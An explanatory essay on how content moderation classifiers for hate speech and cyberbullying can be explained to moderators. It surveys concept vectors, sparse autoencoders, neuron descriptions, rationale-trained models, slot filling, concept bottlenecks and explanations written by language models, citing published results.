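The identity-word shortcut may also be weaker in newer systems. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested large language models as hate speech classifiers. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. When the researchers changed only the group in each sentence, the gaps in false flags shrank towards zero, but the models still missed more hate against some groups than others. Highlights can't reveal that error, because a message that the classifier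 misses never reaches the review queue.

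## The case for examining the features and concepts inside the model

Someone who reads "nobody wants you there, stay home lol" sees one person shutting another out of a group, rather than weighing "nobody" and "home" separately. Supporters of concept-level explanations think moderators should be told that the model detected exclusion, a threat, or contempt. They consider single words too small a unit because people can exclude someone in many ways that have no words in common. Concepts could also help with abuse that the classifier misses, because a platform that knows which concepts its classifier doesn't use can predict which abuse won't reach the moderators' queue.

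### Classifiers with readable inputs

Researchers could examine early cyberbullying classifiers without special tools because their hand-chosen inputs were readable. These inputs could include word counts, the age of the account, and the sender's place in a network of followers. To explain such a classifier, researchers can rank its inputs by importance.

Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017), in *Mean Birds*, did this for Twitter. They collected 1.6 million tweets in the summer of 2016, 650,000 of them through hashtags linked to Gamergate, a dispute about video games that involved severe harassment. Crowdworkers read batches of five to ten tweets and labelled the account behind each batch as a bully, an aggressor, a spammer or normal. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features of each account. When spammers were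 excluded, it identified 60.9% of the bullies, and 55.5% of its "bully" labels were correct.

They ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the label. These are the top twelve, as shares of their combined total:

| Kind of feature | Features | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Followers divided by friends 12.58%, friends 12.56%, followers 11.90%, mutual follows 11.01%, hub score 8.41%, power difference 2.23% | 58.7% |
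| Account activity | Time between posts 11.67%, list subscriptions 9.57%, number of posts 6.01%, account age 4.13% | 31.4% |
| Text | Hashtags 6.20%, links 3.73% | 9.9% |

"Friends" are the accounts that a user follows, and the hub score measures connections to influential accounts. Chatzakou and colleagues dropped the swear-word and hate-word scores before training because the scores of bullies and aggressors did not differ significantly from those of normal users.

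This ranking is easy to understand, but it would give moderators a poor reason to act against anyone. Bullies in the data had fewer friends and followers than other users, but so do many people who don't bully anyone. The feature closest to an imbalance of power, the gap in popularity between a poster and the people they mention, ranks last. The labels were also unreliable, since crowdworkers got only 54% of the bullying cases right on check batches that the researchers had labelled themselves. The ranking covers all the accounts together, so it doesn't explain why the forest classified a particular person as a bully.

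### Finding a concept's direction

If a neural network has learned a concept like contempt, that knowledge is somewhere among its unlabelled intermediate values, called activations. In 2018 Kim and colleagues proposed the concept activation vector as a way to look for a concept there. They worked with images and asked, for example, whether stripes matter to a classifier that recognises zebras.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, adapted the method to text. They wanted to know why abuse classifiers trained on data from before the pandemic missed some of the anti-Asian hate speech that came with COVID-19. Their classifiers used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which condenses a message into one list of numbers before computing a score. The method works like this:

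1. Choose 100 messages that express the concept.
2. Run them through the classifier and record the list of numbers for each.
3. Pick five at random and average their lists. The average is the concept's direction. Repeat this 1,000 times with different picks.
4. Take some other message, shift its list slightly in the concept's direction, and check whether the raw score for abuse rises.
5. Do this for 2,000 random messages and calculate the share whose score rises. Average that share over all 1,000 directions.

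In symbols, for one direction,

$$v_C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j,\qquad S_C(x)=\nabla h(r_x)\cdot v_C,\qquad \text{TCAV}_C=\frac{|\{x\in X:\,S_C(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

where $r_j$ is the list for the $j$-th example of concept $C$, $N$ is the number of examples averaged (here five), $v_C$ is the concept's direction, $r_x$ is the list for message $x$, $h$ is the raw score, and $X$ is the set of random messages. $S_C(x)$ is the rate at which the score changes as the message moves towards the concept.

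Suppose each list had only two numbers and the direction for "exclusion" was (2, 1). For one message, the score rises by 0.4 per unit of the first number and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second, so the rate along that direction is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. If the rate is positive for 1,840 of the 2,000 messages, the classifier's sensitivity to exclusion is 1,840 / 2,000 = 0.92.

Nejadgholi and colleagues counted abuse as explicit if a reader could recognise it from its insults or profanity without knowing about the pandemic. Their implicit examples included "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". The results for three of their classifiers were:

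| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse, first set | Implicit abuse, second set | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, before the pandemic | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| General tweets, before the pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asia | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two older classifiers reacted to open insults and hardly at all to implicit abuse. As a check, the researchers also tried a "concept" made of random tweets and one made of neutral tweets about COVID-19, and both scored 0.00 for every classifier. The older classifiers' mistakes fit their weak reaction to implicit abuse. The Wikipedia classifier's F1, which combines the share of abuse caught with the share of flags that are right on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 on a mostly explicit test set and 0.27 on a mostly implicit one.

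They then used the method to choose new training data. They added one new message at a time to a group of explicit examples and measured how far the group's sensitivity dropped. A large drop suggests that the new message is implicit. Retraining the Wikipedia classifier with the 3,000 most implicit messages raised its F1 on the implicit test set from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding 4,000 messages on which the classifier was least confident raised it to 0.54, and adding all 16,000 available messages raised it to 0.58.

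This is a good result for developers, though it concerns hate speech and not bullying. It is less useful to a moderator reviewing a single flag, because the sensitivity score describes what would happen if messages contained more of a concept, not whether this message contains it. It also counts only whether the abuse score rises, not by how much. A zero can mean that the concept was missing from the training data, that it doesn't matter to the classifier, or that the concept examples have too little in common. The method used to find the concept's direction also matters. Kim and colleagues' original method trains a small classifier to separate concept examples from random ones. When Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this, the results depended so heavily on the random examples that they could not reproduce them, so they switched to averaging.

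### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors only find concepts that someone thought to look for. To find others, researchers could start with the network's neurons, the single units that each produce one number. But Anthropic (2023) judged neurons a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

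A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It takes the model's list of activations for a token, $x$, converts it into a much longer list, $h$, that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the original from that:

$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\Omega(h)$$

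The autoencoder learns the numbers in the matrices $W$ and the lists $b$, and $\sigma$ turns weak or negative values into zeros. Training reduces $\mathcal{L}$. Its first part is the error in the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$, its second part penalizes using many entries of $h$ at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, one public autoencoder turns 768 numbers into about 25,000 features.

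Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept people recognise, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active features, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

A feature also comes without a name. The usual way to label it is to collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label is only correlational, because it describes when a feature is active and not what it does to the output. To find out what it does, researchers switch it off:

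$$x'=x-h_i\,d_i$$

where $h_i$ is the feature's value and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt list. The model then continues from $x'$ instead of $x$. If a feature labelled "exclusion" is active on the pupil's message and switching it off lowers the classifier's score from 0.88 to 0.60, the feature contributed to the flag. If the score stays at 0.88, a moderator should not be told that exclusion was the reason.

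Liu and Deng tested features that should promote a particular word, judging by the model's weights. Across 16 rounds of tests on two language models, in 88% to 100% of cases, switching off such a feature changed the word's score more than switching off a comparison feature. But only about a quarter of the features in the Google Gemma models they examined were tied to a coherent group of output words. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that switching off a feature can mislead, because the model may have a second route to the same answer, making a feature it does use appear not to matter. In one case they discuss, artificially changing the activations altered the answer through a route that the model normally did not use.

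### Results on toxicity and text classification

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for toxic features in GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model. They fed a string of profane and derogatory terms through the autoencoders, picked out the features that were active most often or most strongly, and discarded those with irrelevant labels. This left three to eight per layer. They then had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector.

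Switching the features off lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard retraining on pairs of toxic and harmless text did better for both models. Goyal and colleagues also pushed the activations away from a toxic feature instead of just removing it. A strong push reduced GPT-2's toxicity almost to zero but made its text mostly incoherent. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before. These results show that the features affect toxic output, but the experiment was about what models write, and a classifier may not use the same features to judge a pupil's message.

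Classification studies come closer to the moderator's problem, but their results depend on what the autoencoder features are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers built on these features beat classifiers that used Gemma's activations at the last token of the text. In another study, the rival classifier could combine the ordinary activations of all tokens, and the apparent advantage shrank. Simple methods can also do better than autoencoder features. In a test of switching a model's output language, a direction made by subtracting one average from another scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the version based on autoencoder features, although the two used different layers.

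A supporter could argue that if two classifiers are equally accurate, the one that runs on named features is more useful to moderators. But that is an argument for building a new classifier. A classifier that runs on autoencoder features doesn't explain the platform's existing one, even if both predict the same labels, because the existing one may use other information.

### Unstable features and incomplete labels

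Two autoencoders trained on the same data can produce different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap was sometimes as low as 30%, but they consider the problem fixable. With a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, features from two runs matched with an average similarity of about 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. That is a large improvement, but a platform that retrained its autoencoder would still have to recheck its feature labels, and the explanations moderators see for a familiar kind of post might change.

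A label can also suggest that a feature responds to more texts than it does. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters confirmed that the texts that failed to activate the features resembled the originals. On average, features also responded to a smaller share of the new texts as autoencoders got larger. One known cause is that a specific feature can keep a general one from activating, so a "math" feature may stay at zero because an "algebra" feature is active. A feature for insults might likewise stay at zero on an insult about weight, leading a moderator who saw no "insult" label to conclude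 wrongly that the message was not insulting.

Most of the features did respond to most of the new texts, so this problem affects only a minority of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss experiments that raise a more basic doubt. Researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, and in several settings the features got overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

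### Readable neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that autoencoders may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron and now thinks the field misread it. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

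Cammarata thinks many neurons only seem to respond to unrelated things because they start with one idea and extend to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

Two more careful studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts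 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

For harassment classifiers, the most relevant result is in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions, without training on labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoder features because they are part of the model and don't change unless the model does.

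Critics think the optimism is premature. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a complete explanation of one flag could be far too long to read.

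One possible answer is to summarise the activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The second model can rebuild them well only if the description carries information about them, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Anthropic used the method to audit one of its models before release, not to moderate posts.

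### Moderators have not tested these explanations

There appears to be no published study in which moderators saw concept scores, autoencoder features or neuron descriptions next to a flag. So far, the users of these explanations have been developers and researchers.

A concept label is quick to read but harder to check than a highlighted word. A moderator who sees "contempt detected" has only a name, which a language model may have chosen by summarising a few dozen texts. If a "contempt" feature is active on both friendly insults between teammates and real bullying, its label can't help a moderator tell them apart. Friendly insults are a much harder test than the random text Tigges and colleagues used.

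## The case for training classifiers to give reasons

Highlights and concept labels come from a second program that analyzes a finished classifier. Critics consider such explanations guesses about the model. They want developers to train the classifier to produce reasons along with its verdict, and ideally to derive the verdict from them. This usually means replacing the platform's existing classifier, but the critics accept this because they distrust what a classifier learns from labels alone.

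In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) give some evidence for this distrust. They trained RoBERTa five times on the same hate speech posts, changing only the random seed. All five versions had an F1 of about 80%. But of two with identical F1 scores, one correctly classified 63% of test sentences that mention a group positively, and the other only 23%. The labels did not determine whether the model would learn to recognise hate or just the names of groups.

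### Attention weights

Many neural classifiers already contain numbers that look like reasons. An attention layer computes a weight for each word, and the classifier then scores a weighted average of the words. One common form is

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot s)}{\sum_j\exp(h_j\cdot s)},\qquad m=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$, $s$ is a list that represents what the layer is looking for, $a_i$ is the attention weight, and $m$ is the average that goes on to the output layer. Suppose the products $h_i\cdot s$ for "you absolute whale" are 1, 0 and 2. The weights are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so "whale" makes up two thirds of the average.

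Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain a decision at all, but early work understandably read them as explanations. They are positive, they add up to 1, and the classifier computes them anyway. Unlike LIME's weights, they are also part of the calculation that leads to the score. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) compares such a layer to asking which word is the most important. BERT is harder to read this way because it computes twelve sets of weights in every layer and each layer mixes the words together.

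### Learning from human rationales

If a classifier's attention doesn't fall on sensible words by itself, developers can train it to, using rationales from people. In 2020 Mathew and colleagues published HateXplain, the first large hate speech dataset with such rationales. It contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab. Crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the group it targeted, and marked the words that justified a "hateful" or "offensive" label. Three people labelled each post, and the majority label was used, except in 919 cases where all three chose different labels. Annotators marked an average of between five and six words per hateful or offensive post.

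To turn the marks into a training target, the researchers averaged them across annotators and rescaled them to add up to 1, like attention weights. They then trained the classifier on two goals at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=-\sum_i r_i\log a_i$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $r_i$ is the target for word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale matters. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ is smallest when the classifier's attention matches the target.

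The results below use attention as the explanation. Token F1 measures how well the words with the most attention match the words people marked. The BiRNN is an older kind of network that reads a message word by word in both directions.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiRNN with attention | 62.1% | 0.369 |
| BiRNN trained on rationales | 62.9% | 0.506 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.497 |
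| BERT trained on rationales | 69.8% | 0.411 |

The most accurate classifier did not have the best explanations. Training on rationales made BERT slightly more accurate, but its attention matched human rationales less well than it did without that training. Its explanations also became less faithful by one measure. When BERT received only the five words with the most attention, its confidence fell by 0.160 on average, compared with 0.057 without rationale training. This may be because words can affect BERT's score in many ways besides its last layer of attention, so training can change that layer's attention without changing what decides the label.

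Supporters can point out that the researchers chose $\lambda$ for the best classification, not the best explanations. Rationale training also reduced bias. On posts that mention a particular group, BERT's score for telling abusive posts from normal ones rose from 0.762 to 0.807, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

HateXplain's labels are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) puts agreement between its annotators at 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments labelled by two experts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and found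 problems in 335, including posts that insulted groups but were labelled normal. They reviewed only posts that their own model had supposedly got wrong, so they may have been inclined to favour its predictions, but even half as many problems would matter.

Moderators also have reason to be cautious about the words a classifier highlights when it flags a harmless message by mistake. Annotators marked no words in normal posts, and the training target for those posts spreads attention evenly, so the classifier gets no examples of what to highlight in such cases.

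### X-MuTeST

BERT and the BiRNN are now old models, and rationale training has moved on. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, published in January, collected rationales for 6,004 posts in Hindi, 4,492 in Telugu and 6,334 in English. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a multilingual relative of BERT on labels and human rationales together. The rationale gets 30% of the weight in the combined loss.
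2. Continue training, but replace the human rationales with words that the model itself treats as important. The rationale's weight rises to 60% or 70%, depending on the language.
3. Add the words that Llama 3.1, a separate language model, picks out when prompted.

To find the important words for step 2, the program runs the classifier on each word and each run of two or three neighbouring words, and compares each score with the full message's score. Oddly, the published formula gives a word more importance the further its own score is from the full message's score. For "you whale", which scores 0.75 in the earlier example, "you" alone scores 0.10 and "whale" alone scores 0.15, so the formula rates "you" as slightly more important. This may be a mistake in the paper and not in the code.

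| Language | Measure | Labels only | With human rationales | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | Accuracy | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| | Token F1 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.623 |
| Hindi | Accuracy | 85.4% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| | Token F1 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.434 |
| English | Accuracy | 83.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| | Token F1 | 0.393 | 0.474 | 0.513 |

Here, unlike in HateXplain, accuracy and agreement with human rationales rise together in all three languages. This is the best evidence so far that the two goals don't have to conflict.

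The Llama step weakens the case, though. Llama 3.1 plays no part in the classifier's verdict, so the words it adds are the kind of outside guess this approach was meant to replace. A model can also evidently mark the right words and still misjudge the post. On the Hindi posts, the words Llama chose on its own matched human rationales almost as well as the full method's (0.426 against 0.434), but it got only 51.7% of the labels right.

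### Filling in the parts of a rule

A rationale shows which words matter but not why they break a rule. Calabrese and colleagues argue that classifiers can't learn the reason from examples, because it is in the policy. Someone who knows that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" is not still can't tell whether "Artists are parasites" is hate speech. The Facebook rule they quote forbids dehumanising comparisons based on protected characteristics, which include immigration status but not profession.

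They therefore split each rule into slots, and trained a model to fill the slots with words from the post:

| Slot | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Immigrants" | "Artists" |
| Protected characteristic | "Immigrants" | (empty) |
| Dehumanising comparison | "are parasites" | "are parasites" |
| Result | Breaks the rule | Doesn't break the rule |

The model first produces a sketch of which slots the post contains and then fills them in. A fixed rule then finds that the post breaks the policy if every slot for some type of abuse is full, unless another slot shows that the writer rejects the message, as in "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty". The verdict depends only on the slots, so they are the actual grounds for it. The model's reasons for putting a word in a slot remain as opaque as in any neural network.

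The training data, PLEAD, consists of 3,535 English posts, 900 of them not hateful. Crowdworkers had to pass a quiz on each rule before tagging posts, and three workers tagged each post. The posts are unusually hard to classify because people originally wrote them to fool a hate speech classifier. Most of the posts that are not hateful lack just one slot or quote hate speech to reject it.

The best model had a production F1 of 52.96%. This measure breaks each filled-in structure into pieces, such as "the target is 'Immigrants'", and compares them with those in the human version. The model reproduced the whole structure exactly for only 13.9% of posts. On harmless posts its production F1 was 36.2%, while one annotator compared with the others scored 61.5%. The model also did worse on verdicts, with an F1 of 74.8%, about five points below RoBERTa trained on labels alone.

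Two years later, in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) still considered this the best model available, but its tags were wrong too often, so they used human-made tags in their study of Snapchat moderators. No better score on the same test seems to have appeared since. Newer language models could probably beat it, since the 2022 system used BART, a small model by current standards.

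Some of the errors are easy to spot. In a post about keeping foxes away because they steal food, the model gave the target as "apes", a word that doesn't occur in the post. A moderator would see at once that the model had made a mistake, but couldn't tell that from a score of 0.8 alone. Other errors are subtler. When a post mentioned several groups, the model often attached the insult to the wrong one, and it tended to read criticism of a hateful speaker as an insult.

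### Verdicts built from readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model applies the same principle to concepts instead of spans of text. It rates a message on a set of concepts and then computes the verdict from those ratings alone. Concept vectors and autoencoder features, by contrast, describe a classifier that might not use them to reach its verdict.

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use adjectives such as "derogatory", "degrading" and "prejudiced" as concepts. Social scientists drew up the list. For each adjective, a program asks Llama whether it describes the message and reads off the probability that the answer begins with "yes":

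$$v_a=\sum_{y\in Y}\Pr(y\mid \text{question about adjective } a \text{ and the message})$$

where $Y$ contains the different ways of writing "yes". If Llama gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the message scores 0.8 on that adjective. Using probabilities means that the same message always gets the same ratings, which isn't true of answers that a language model generates at random. A small network with about 76,000 adjustable numbers then learns which adjectives matter for each label.

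The researchers tested this on five datasets of offensive language, trolling, hate speech and replies to hate speech. The adjectives had an average macro-F1, which weights every label equally, of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned transformer, a model with 560 million parameters. The adjectives did slightly better on two datasets. They did much worse at sorting replies to hate speech into types such as facts, humour and questions (0.630 against 0.746), possibly because adjectives describe tone better than they describe what a reply does.

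This is a small sacrifice for a readable verdict, but only half of the system is readable. A moderator can see that a message scored 0.9 on "degrading" but not why Llama gave it that score, and the researchers say they don't solve that problem. The method also needs a separate Llama query for each adjective, so every message takes many runs of a large model.

In *Gated Concept Adapters* (November 2026), Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor let the classifier learn its own concepts. They attached small modules to several layers of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and computed the verdict from the modules' outputs. On toxic comments, F1 for the main label fell only from 0.716 to 0.708. To check whether the verdict depended on the concepts, they deleted the ones that most supported a correct "toxic" verdict. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003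 when they deleted the same number of random concepts.

Developers could also adjust the concepts. The researchers learned to turn some of them up or down without retraining the rest of the model. This roughly halved how much the raw score changed when they swapped one identity for another in a comment, but lowered F1 by another 0.01.

But these concepts have no names until training is over. A language model then guesses the names, as with autoencoder features. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a convincing name with weak evidence can mislead people. With adjectives, developers know the names from the start, but they must trust another model's ratings instead of using the classifier's own, as they can with learned concepts.

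### Reasons in cyberbullying data

The largest body of cyberbullying work with rationales uses tweets that mix Hindi and English. *GenEx* (Maity, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes BullyExplain, a dataset of 6,084 such tweets, 3,050 of them labelled as bullying. Three students, trained on 300 examples that PhD researchers had tagged, marked the type of target and the words that justified each bullying label. Their agreement on rationales was 0.74, well above HateXplain's, though the two figures come from different measures. About a third of the bullying tweets attacked someone's relatives or friends, and hate speech rules would mostly miss these attacks.

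The same group trained two kinds of model on these tweets. The one that Maity, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Explain Thyself Bully*, describe predicts the bullying label, rationale, target and sentiment together, and minimises a weighted sum of the four errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k\mathcal{L}_k$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the error on task $k$ and $\beta_k$ its weight. The predicted rationale and sentiment also feed into the final layer that decides whether a tweet is bullying. They influence the verdict without fully determining it, because other information reaches that layer too.

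GenEx, the other model, generates all four answers as one line of text, with the rationale first. A separate model of everyday cause and effect supplies it with guesses about what the writer intended and what effect the tweet would have. GenEx therefore addresses intent more directly than most classifiers do, but the guesses are based on an English translation of a single tweet. Both papers report better results than earlier methods.

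The labels are a bigger problem than the models. The *GenEx* paper uses the standard definition of cyberbullying, which includes repetition, but the students worked with isolated tweets. In one tweet labeled as bullying, the writer recalls being called fat by a friend and making a quick retort. This could easily be a funny story about two equals. A model trained on that label and the highlighted words learns to classify banter as bullying and give reasons for doing so.

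Other researchers have used or extended this material. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) trains models on human rationales from HateXplain and from BullySent, the collection behind BullyExplain, and notes that inconsistent spelling makes the Hindi-English rationales harder to match. *Meme-ingful Analysis*, by Jha, Maity and colleagues, introduces a dataset of bullying memes with the relevant words and parts of the image marked. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists hate speech rationale datasets in Vietnamese, Persian and Brazilian Portuguese, as well as in Tamil and Kannada mixed with English.

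### The cost of labelled reasons

The main objection is practical. Marking reasons takes much longer than choosing a label, and people need training to do it consistently. Rehman and colleagues found agreement among their annotators too low at first, so they gave them more guidance and had them tag the posts again. A platform would have to pay for this work in every language it serves, and moderators who read thousands of posts would not welcome more tagging.

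The work also ties the model to one policy. If a platform adds profession to its protected characteristics, a model trained on PLEAD will keep leaving the protected characteristic slot empty for "artists" until someone tags new examples. Calabrese and colleagues reply that an ordinary classifier would need new labels too. Slots may make some changes easier. If the platform bans dehumanising comparisons of any target, developers can in principle drop the protected characteristic from the final rule without changing the rest of the model.

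The stronger reply is that language models can now produce the tags. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o annotation guidelines and had it tag the intent of a passage, such as a threat or derogation, and the groups mentioned. They trained a smaller model to imitate these tags, inserted the tags into posts, and trained a hate speech classifier on the result. They also made a second version with a tagger trained on PLEAD's human tags, and compared the two in nine combinations of training and test data.

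GPT-4o's intent tags led to a higher F1 than PLEAD's in eight of the nine cases. In one case, where the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 was 73.0 with GPT-4o's tags, 56.5 with PLEAD's and 51.7 with no tags. The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because its tagger was trained on posts from the same datasets. Still, developers got useful tags without paying anyone to label posts, and the researchers later tested the tags with crowdworkers. Group tags were less successful and often made the classifier worse.

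Adding tags to a post doesn't guarantee that the classifier bases its verdict on them. In PLEAD's design, a fixed rule computes the verdict from the slots, but Carvallo and colleagues' classifier takes the whole post with the tags added, so its verdict can depend on some other word instead of a tag. Carvallo and colleagues note that mistakes in the tags carry through to the classifier, and that their results may depend on GPT-4o.

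*Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) uses language models to draft both the labels and the explanations for a cyberbullying dataset, in one version by a majority vote among several differently prompted models. A classifier trained on such drafts can inherit the language models' misunderstandings. In a Hindi post that Rehman and colleagues discuss, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model all marked the word for "dogs" as abusive but missed the words for taking offence and for barking, which a Hindi-speaking annotator had also marked. Newer models may well catch both, but a platform would need Hindi speakers to check.

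## The case for reasons written by a language model

Language models can also explain a verdict in ordinary sentences. For "nobody wants you there, stay home lol", a model might write: "This message tells the recipient that the group doesn't want them at an event. The harassment rule forbids encouraging others to exclude someone. The same sender has posted two similar messages since Monday." That takes about ten seconds to read, more than twice the four seconds per item that one volunteer moderator described. But the moderator learns which rule to check and can look for repetition in the sender's messages since Monday.

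Supporters think explanations written by a language model can describe abuse that can't be identified from any single word. Kath and colleagues give the example "He's one of those people", which is hateful only if the reader works out who "those people" are and what the speaker is implying. The label "hate speech" doesn't contain that step, so a classifier trained only on labels may never learn it. They describe a method called HARE, in which a language model writes down the targeted group and the implied meaning before it classifies the post. This ability could matter even more for cyberbullying. Huang and colleagues describe how bullying may begin with sarcasm, exclusion and hostile attention slowly building around one person. A model that reads the whole session could describe that pattern in a sentence, in the moderator's preferred language.

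OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) adds that a language model can read the platform's policy, which is not given to a classifier trained on labels. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI on the release. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises the model because it "can explain why it has made the moderation decisions it has". How far this is true of any system depends on when the model writes the explanation and whether the same model made the decision.

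### Three ways to produce a written reason

Each token a language model generates depends on everything before it, so the order of explanation and verdict matters. Let $x$ be the message together with the policy, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the verdict. $P$ is the model that decides, and $Q$ is a separate model that only explains.

| Design | Probability of producing $e$ and $y$ |
|---|---|
| A model reasons, then decides | $P(e\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,e)$ |
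| A model decides, then explains | $P(y\mid x)\,P(e\mid x,y)$ |
| A second model explains a classifier's verdict | $P(y\mid x)\,Q(e\mid x,y)$ |

When a model reasons before deciding, it computes the verdict from both the message and its written explanation, so the explanation can change the outcome. But "violation" may already be so likely that the model would reach that verdict whatever it wrote. The explanation describes how the model may have reached its verdict, and researchers need separate tests to find out whether it did so that way.

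When a language model gives its decision before its explanation, the explanation cannot affect the decision. The same network produces both, so the explanation may draw on some of the information behind the decision. But once the text contains the words "breaks the rule", the most likely continuation is an argument that the post breaks it.

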